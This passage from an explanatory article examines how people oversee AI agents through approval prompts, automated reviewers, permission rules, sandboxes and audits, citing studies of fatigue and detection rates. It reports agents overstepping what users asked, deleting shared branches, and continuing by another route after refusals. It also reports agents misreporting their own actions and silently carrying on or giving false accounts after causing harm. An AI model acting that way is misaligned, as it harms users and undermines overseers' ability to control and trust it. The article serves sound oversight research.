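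Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 cases. In another group of 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. All the reports describe problems, so they show how approval can fail but not how often it does.

Some approval prompts are too long to read quickly. When Zhong and colleagues asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace one word in a file, it requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking for approval of `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A person who accepted after one harmless edit would also be approving later edits they had not seen.

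A command to delete branches is easy to understand, but it may not be what the programmer wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and it issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. The person who gave the instruction has an advantage over any other reviewer because they know what it meant, but only if they read the command.

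### How closely people say they read

Reading every prompt takes time that the agent was supposed to save. One programmer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said this defeats the purpose, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the paper's survey of 107 practitioners, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

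People try to save their attention for risky requests. About three-quarters of the respondents checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and almost all were more willing to grant read-only access. This is a sensible way to protect files from damage, but it can miss leaks. An agent that reads a password may send it elsewhere, and restoring a backup can't undo that.

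Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewing the code after the agent has finished can still catch a bad line, but it may not reveal that a command deleted a branch or leaked a password.

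Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

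These habits are self-reported, and people who often approve just one of the seven types of action with little scrutiny aren't necessarily careless. For some projects, internet access or software installation may need little review. The surveys show that attention is uneven, but they don't measure whether people catch the commands that matter.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company acknowledged that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but took the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reviewing them.

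The approval rate alone does not prove this. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and there is no reason to refuse the others, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts. A reviewer who approves 97% refuses 30 in every 1,000. Those 30 might be the dangerous command and 29 harmless ones that would have wasted time. But a reviewer who refused 30 prompts at random would have the same approval rate and only a 3% chance of stopping the dangerous one. Override rates for drug alerts have the same weakness.

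Users' efforts to avoid reviewing each command are better evidence that they dislike it. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any command that started Python or a similar program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These choices also affect the approval rate, which covers only the prompts that users still receive.

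Anthropic contrasted the 3% of single actions that users refuse with the 39% of plans they reject. A plan describes how the agent proposes to carry out a task, and the user reads it before work begins. The contrast seems to show that people think harder about plans, but a plan also gives them more to object to. Suppose a plan contains 16 separate choices, and the user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each. The chance of at least one objection is

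1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%

The same readiness to object could therefore produce both figures. The reasons for refusing also differ. A user may reject a plan without having spotted a danger, because they prefer another design or have thought of a new requirement, and the agent then writes another draft. People may also ask for plans mainly when a task is difficult. The 39% shows that users will say no to an agent, but comparing their vigilance between plans and single prompts would require putting the same dangerous step into both.

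*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends collecting evidence that human approval works, such as how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also recommends planting incorrect proposals to see whether reviewers notice them, and blocking the planted actions before they take effect. Anthropic had used a similar method to compare people with its automated reviewer.

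### The planted command

Anthropic published a study in August 2026 in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

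The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the automated reviewer stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, and that the testers stopped 6 that it had allowed. Both must therefore have stopped the other 137 of the testers' 143, which leaves 110 commands that neither stopped.

| | Automated reviewer stopped it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
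|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Stopping every command that either a person or the automated reviewer refused would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the automated reviewer caught alone. People stopped 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer caught but only 5% of those it missed. If human and automated mistakes had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the automated reviewer missed, instead of 6. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise, so a person in this situation is a poor backup for the software.

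Testers caught the planted command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's detection rate did not change. The drop resembles the habituation researchers have found with security warnings. The prevalence effect may also contribute, since testers who had seen 50 safe prompts had good reason to expect another. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random. If it did not, the late group might have contained more careless testers from the start, because those who clicked quickly might have reached more prompts.

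Fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the failures. If everyone had performed at the early rate of 17%, the testers would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and still approved more than 870. Most testers either did not read the command, did not recognise the danger or did not care about it in that setting.

The testers may well not have cared, since they were not working on their own code and a destructive command in a temporary test environment would not have harmed them. A programmer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt and knows more about what the command could damage. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating their work, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% is therefore an unreliable estimate of how often programmers catch dangerous commands in their own projects. But programmers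 would have to catch them more than six times as often as the testers did to match the automated reviewer.

Anthropic also did not report how often the testers refused safe commands. That rate matters because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. This is less of a concern for the automated reviewer, because an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. That version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, which is close to the 11% of planted commands missed in the later study. The automated reviewer's result is therefore easier to believe than the exact figure for people.

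Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product that performed better, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. It published the study in the article that announced auto mode as the default, where it also reported that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). The commercial interest does not make the counts wrong, but a study by an outside group that chose its own commands and tested programmers on their own projects would provide stronger evidence.

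Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic counted an action as serious if it was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live database. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The difference across all sessions could also be larger or smaller, because the safety systems may have flagged a larger share of sessions in one mode than in the other.

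By 12 November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, with a few exceptions, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its earlier article called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The 1,053-tester study suggests that few people check this carefully, but it does not show how well someone who did would perform.

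### Reviewing agents' code over seven months

Programmers also review the code that agents write, and open-source projects keep public records of these reviews. An agent submits its work as a pull request, and a person can approve it, comment on it or ask for changes. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. They compared each person's earlier and later reviews, and divided the reviews into tenths by how many the person had already done.

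| | Comparison | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | Halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Median delay before the review | Halves | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |
| Reviews that asked for changes | First and last tenths | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | First and last tenths | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | First and last tenths | 18.6 | 13.5 |

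Approval rates rose for just over half of the reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for the rest. The reviewers whose rates rose most also tended to make fewer comments. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code would have approved more of it but inspected it as closely as before.

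This argument is weaker than it looks. Reviewers comment mainly when they have something to criticise, so a person who reviews better code with the same care will approve more often and comment less. The longer delay is also ambiguous, because it is measured from when the pull request is opened to when it is reviewed. Someone who leaves a request waiting for 13 hours may then spend two minutes or an hour reading it.

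Yu and colleagues also looked at code written by people in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7% of the time and human code 37.8% of the time. By June, the approval rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' code was about ten points higher. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient about all code. The comparison followed groups over time and did not match each reviewer's decisions on the two kinds of code.

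Improvements in the agents could also explain a change that affects only their code. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time by fitting a statistical model to each reviewer's record, and found that experience predicted approval better than the date did. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Pull requests stayed about the same size, but size does not measure quality.

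Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. Reviewers had become too trusting if their later approvals let through more defects, but if those approvals let through fewer, the reviewers may have been right to relax, or even too suspicious at first. The data fit either account, so the study is good evidence that review changes with experience but not that it gets worse.

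### Code that looks fine

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom said they had noticed their own carelessness only after something went wrong. The researchers then ran an experiment to count how many people would find planted defects, asking 36 people to complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the error. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements.

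Participants had to pass the checks before handing in their work, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They completed three tasks, one of each kind, saw their results, and then did three more.

The reviewers fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it, so asking them whether they were sure would not have separated good work from bad. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though finding and repairing a fault also takes time.

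Few of the failures came from people who did nothing. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks in some way. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far this work got:

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any evaluation beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
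| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

Two more people fixed a defect without going through all these stages. The largest drop was between the people who did something and those who examined a risk that mattered. One task asked for a program that added up a member's charges and subtracted refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. In five cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal a defect but failed to see what it meant.

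Many participants tried to check the work but did not know what to test, so these failures differ from reflexive approval. Participants who rated themselves as advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners, although these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference. A slower or more prominent approval prompt would do little to help someone who does not know how to find the fault.

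Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Seeing their results may have helped, but practice could also explain the improvement. The gain came mainly from recognising more of the problems, not from more people doing extra checks. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so they justify further research but are too few to estimate how fast caution fades.

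The 39% also depends on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, which is probably far more than a programmer would meet with a good agent. The prevalence effect could therefore lower detection in real work. But some participants said they made less effort because the tasks felt unimportant, so detection could also be higher on real projects.

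### What experienced users do

Experienced users of coding agents approve fewer actions one by one than new users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

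Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. Anthropic concluded that experienced users still supervised the agent, but did so by letting it work and stepping in when something needed correction, instead of approving each action in advance.

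This is plausible, but a higher interruption rate does not prove better supervision. Users who approve each action can correct the agent by refusing a prompt, but those who have turned the prompts off have to interrupt it, so some of the increase may be interruptions replacing refusals. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

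Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, users wanted to supply missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others stopped it because they had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey gave similar reasons for stepping in. The most common, selected by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% selected a risky or destructive command.

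The surveyed developers who gave agents more autonomy also showed little sign of compensating with other precautions. They tended to approve more actions without close review when prompts appeared, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. These answers are compatible with Anthropic's records if experienced users watch mainly for wasted work.

Watching the agent can prevent wasted work because a misunderstanding usually develops over several steps, giving the user time to notice. But a command that deletes files or sends a password to another computer may finish in less than a second. The user then has almost no time to take over, and interrupting the agent can stop only what it does next.

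## Other ways to divide decisions between people and AI agents

A person who cannot stop a fast command in time can instead write a rule beforehand to allow, block or ask about every action of a certain kind. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether such rules protect people better than approving each action. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions over a day of email, travel and banking. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, which means actions nobody had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

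One group of participants approved or refused each action. In a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions, allowed eight and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Per-action approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
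|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that concerned overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Share of overreach prompts that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Share of all overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The automated-review figures also reflect human decisions, because the AI model left the decision on every overreach action to the participant.

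The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules. These prompted participants to decide on 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions, and participants approved 133 of them. "Allow" rules let another 15 run, and "never" rules blocked only 31.

"Ask" was often a reasonable choice because the categories were broad. Spending money, for example, covered both the airport ride that the user had requested and travel insurance that the user had not. But people also chose "ask" in 23 of 35 cases for private information, where "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, although they could not have known that in advance. Before the simulated day, participants had also said they would never allow certain overreach actions. When 56 of these later reached them through "ask" rules, they approved 24.

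The "ask" rules explain why so many decisions came back to people, but not why people approved so many of them. "Never" rules blocked some actions that participants would have refused anyway, which raises the approval rate among the rest. But even with the automatic outcomes included, 60% of overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% under per-action approval. Yan did not ask participants for their reasons. Writing rules may have made them feel protected, but this is a guess, and all three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

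Late in recruitment, Yan assigned every new participant to the rules group rather than at random. The gap was similar, at 25.0 points, among participants recruited before that change. An action can also overreach without doing harm. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Still, the rules group had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions.

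### The share of bad actions

Under per-action approval, Yan's participants blocked 60% of overreach, while the testers in Anthropic's coding study stopped 13.6% of planted commands. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, but each coding tester saw only one planted command among ordinary prompts. The prevalence effect could explain part of the difference.

The difference in how often actions were bad could in principle be large enough to explain the difference in how many were caught. Under the formula from vigilance research, a person with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2 who tries to make as few errors as possible will catch 78% of bad actions when 39% of actions are bad, and 17% when 2% are. But the studies also differed in who took part and what they had to judge. Yan described each action in plain language, while the coding testers had to interpret commands.

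A comparison within Yan's experiment does not support the hypothesis. Automated review raised the share of prompts that involved overreach from 39% to 70%, yet people refused a slightly smaller proportion of the overreach. But ten prompts may be too few for people to learn how common bad actions are. A proper test would show people the same actions and vary only the proportion that are bad.

### Moving the decision earlier or later

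Besides standing rules, there are several alternatives to approving each action, and developers can combine them:

| Arrangement | What the person decides | When | With what information | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Whether the approach is right | Before work starts | A description of the intended steps | The agent departs from the plan, or the plan omits a harmful detail |
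| Bounded workspace | Which files, accounts and networks the agent can reach | Before work starts, with later exceptions | An estimate of what the task needs | The agent does damage inside the boundary |
| Automated review | Only what the reviewing model passes on | During the work | The action in question | The model allows a harmful action that the person never sees |
| Reversible actions | Whether to keep the changes | Before they become final | The changes themselves | The person overlooks a bad change, or the effect cannot be undone |
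| Live steering | When to interrupt and what to correct | During the work | A changing display of activity | The action finishes first, or the error looks like progress |
| Audit afterwards | Whether to accept, repair or report the work | After the work | The result and a record of the steps | The harm has already happened, or the record is too long to check |

A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes a purpose, but the agent may not carry it out faithfully. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use three commercial agents. One of the most common errors was that the action an agent listed differed from the one it took. In a travel task, for example, the agent listed that it had clicked 4 July as the start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July. Approving the plan would not have prevented this error, and the user could not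 have found it by reading the list of completed actions.

Bounded workspaces limit the damage without requiring anyone to notice an error. They are also common. Wang, Li and Tian (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, 2026) surveyed 21 commercial and open-source agents in April 2026 and found boundaries in 16, approval prompts in 15 and user-written policies in 14. But only 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed involved harm outside the project the agent was working on, so even a perfect boundary around the project would not have prevented most of them.

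A tight boundary also blocks legitimate work, such as tests that need files outside it. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that then offer to rerun the failed command without the boundary, and repeated offers lead users to switch the boundary off. Wang and colleagues add that each "always allow" click widens a boundary and nothing later narrows it.

Under automated review, a person decides only on actions that an AI model considers risky or cannot settle. In the flagged sessions Anthropic compared, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested was less common with automated review than with manual approval (2.4% against 6.3%). An AI model graded the harm, and the rate was lower with automated review at every level of severity.

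The way Anthropic's safety systems selected these sessions could account for the whole gap. If they flagged automated sessions at 2.6 times the rate of manual ones, the harm in flagged sessions would be equally common across all sessions in both modes. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share data.

When an agent's actions can be undone, a person can judge their results instead of predicting them from a command. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, the software that organises a computer's files, that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less.

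This is strong evidence that the design works technically, but not that people will inspect the changes carefully before accepting them. A filesystem also can't take back a leaked password, a payment or an email. Among the reported cases where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable, including some lost work that staged changes might have saved.

Live steering is already common among programmers. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents while the agents were working. A driver who shares control of a steering wheel can feel what the automation is doing, but a person steering a software agent has to work it out from text and screenshots. Six of the eight people in Zhou and colleagues' study said they were unsure when to check, even though they could take control at any time.

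A display that focuses on a few meaningful signs may help people supervise an agent. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a biology laboratory that tests whether agents can analyse videos of walking fruit flies. A researcher plotted the positions of a left and a right leg, which should alternate, so a glance at the plot could reveal a badly wrong analysis. A subtler mistake might not show in the plot. For example, an agent could label every movement one video frame out of place because some programming languages number items from zero and others from one. The laboratory used these plots to check finished work, so the example suggests what a live display might show but does not test one.

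Audits can catch errors that checking the final result misses. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to average the speeds of several flies, but it used the speed of only one. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

Such reviews can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. An agent's own summary is shorter but may be wrong. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent had reacted to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in another 11%.

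### What a prompt should show

Some actions still need a person's approval before they run, and the information in the approval prompt affects how well people decide. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file called "report" and asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, and only the earlier copying shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

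Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four types of prompt on cases of this kind and on simpler violations. Each of 80 volunteers used one type for 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. The first and simplest type briefly described the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the recipient and the file. The third also gave the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the agent had built the attachment from full invoices.

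| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Instruction and combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better information made people more cautious and also better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. If refusing an unsafe request counts as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm, *d′* rises from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the combined effect. The criterion falls from 0.75 to 0.19, which means people also became more willing to refuse.

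Most of the gain came from adding facts. Stating the combined effect was a further 7.9 percentage points better than the log after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, 7 of 30 unsafe requests got through with either prompt. The statements in the experiment were always correct, while a real system has to work them out. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' software detected 89% of violations, and a confident summary that missed one could encourage automation bias.

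The fuller prompts also take longer. Fifty decisions would take about 28 minutes with the combined effect and 14 with the short description. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare, but their experiment could not test this because half the requests were unsafe. The results support showing fuller prompts for a few consequential actions, but not before every command.

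The interviews by Salerno and colleagues suggest two further improvements. People wanted to know whether they could undo an action, so a prompt could say whether the action is reversible and require extra confirmation if it is not. They also needed a clearer way to refuse. After one programmer turned down several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and he could not tell whether it still respected the limits he had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend separating "do not do this" from "do not try to achieve this by any means". Nobody has tested whether either change leads to better decisions.

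### How often to interrupt

Frequent checks of an agent's work take up the user's time, but if checks are rare, an early mistake can spoil all the later steps. Zhou and colleagues modelled this trade-off mathematically in work presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. At each check, the user confirms the work so far if it is correct. If it is not, the user goes back to the last confirmed step, examines each later step until the first error appears, and tells the agent how to fix it. The agent then redoes the work from the step with the error. The researchers use the model to find the checks that minimise the expected total time.

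A simplified version shows how the balance works. Suppose a task has *n* steps and the person checks after every *k* of them. Each check takes *c* seconds, examining a step takes *d* seconds and redoing one takes *r* seconds. The probability that the task contains an error is *q*, there is never more than one, and it is equally likely at any step. Leaving aside the time to explain the fix, which does not depend on *k*, the expected extra time is

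*nc*/*k* + *q*(*k* + 1)(*d* + *r*)/2

The first term is the time spent on checks. The second is the expected time to find the error and redo the work, which grows with the distance between checks. With *n* = 12, *c* = 8, *d* = 2 and *r* = 10, the results are:

| Check after every | Extra time if an error is certain | Extra time if the chance of an error is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 108 s | 97 s |
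| 4 steps | 54 s | 27 s |
| 12 steps (the end only) | 86 s | 16 s |

With an unreliable agent, checking every four steps is best. With a reliable one, the person saves time by waiting until the end.

Zhou and colleagues tested their full model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks placed by the model and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the model's checks. These checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

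The agents in this test had assumed success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, so they would complete only about a third of tasks without an error. Almost every trial contained an error. Under the same model, a more reliable agent would need fewer checks. The model also assumes that people recognise an error whenever they check, although participants in the earlier eight-person study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials.

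A larger limitation is that the model accounts only for time. Even an efficient schedule doesn't help if the check comes after an agent has deleted the wrong database. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other factors, such as money and risk, and requiring checks for high-stakes actions. These checks have to come before the action, but checks for ordinary mistakes can wait until a batch of work is ready.

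### Better judgement or fewer decisions

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who delegate work get less practice in the skills they need to judge it. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If tired users approve any fluent plan and developers train agents on those approvals, the training favors plans that are easy to skim, and later agents become harder to supervise.

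Mitchell and colleagues propose ways to keep reviewers thinking. A reviewer could record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what assumption an approval rests on. Employers could rotate reviewers, give them regular work without AI and plant known errors to see whether they notice. Mitchell and colleagues admit that users may dislike the extra effort and that tracking reviewers' behaviour is workplace surveillance. Their paper argues for these remedies but does not test them. Some of its evidence on declining skills comes from people writing essays with AI, which is a different task from supervising an agent.

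Passi and Singh put more of the responsibility on the companies that build and deploy agents. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand what the system can do, can see what it is doing and can control it. A pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. They want builders to let users trace each part of a result to the steps that produced it, and employers to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop the work. They warn that without these measures, the user is mainly there to take the blame.

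Anthropic argues that AI agents should ask people for fewer approvals. Its permission prompts required people to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, which it says made them more likely to miss something important. Its automated reviewer also caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did, so people could leave routine actions to the reviewer and concentrate on plans and high-stakes changes.

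Wang and colleagues object that an AI reviewer may lack the information it needs. A user who says "fix this bug" has not said which files must be preserved, and even a perfect model cannot know an intention the user never expressed. This is a good argument for asking the user when an instruction is ambiguous, but users may still not read prompts about routine commands. Wang and colleagues also point out that none of the 21 agents they surveyed relied on AI review alone. But what companies had chosen to sell by April 2026 does not establish what works best, and within four months Anthropic had made automated review its default for many users.

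Both sides want to save human attention for decisions that need it. They differ on whether people will decide well once the routine prompts are gone. In Yan's experiment, people who received 10 prompts instead of 18 were no better at refusing overreach. Hossain and colleagues found clearer gains from better information. Removing routine prompts can save time, but the remaining ones probably need redesigning too.

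Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses the problem through system design. It covers high-risk systems, such as AI used to select job applicants, but would not cover most coding agents. Companies must supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

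Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the duties until as late as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The date in force depends on whether legislators have adopted that delay.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. Mackworth found that urging people to be attentive did not improve their watchkeeping, and developers who had heard of security problems with agents were no more careful than others. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize current rules for listing what overseers must be able to do while barely addressing whether they realistically can. A company could meet the awareness requirement more convincingly by planting errors and measuring how many its reviewers catch.
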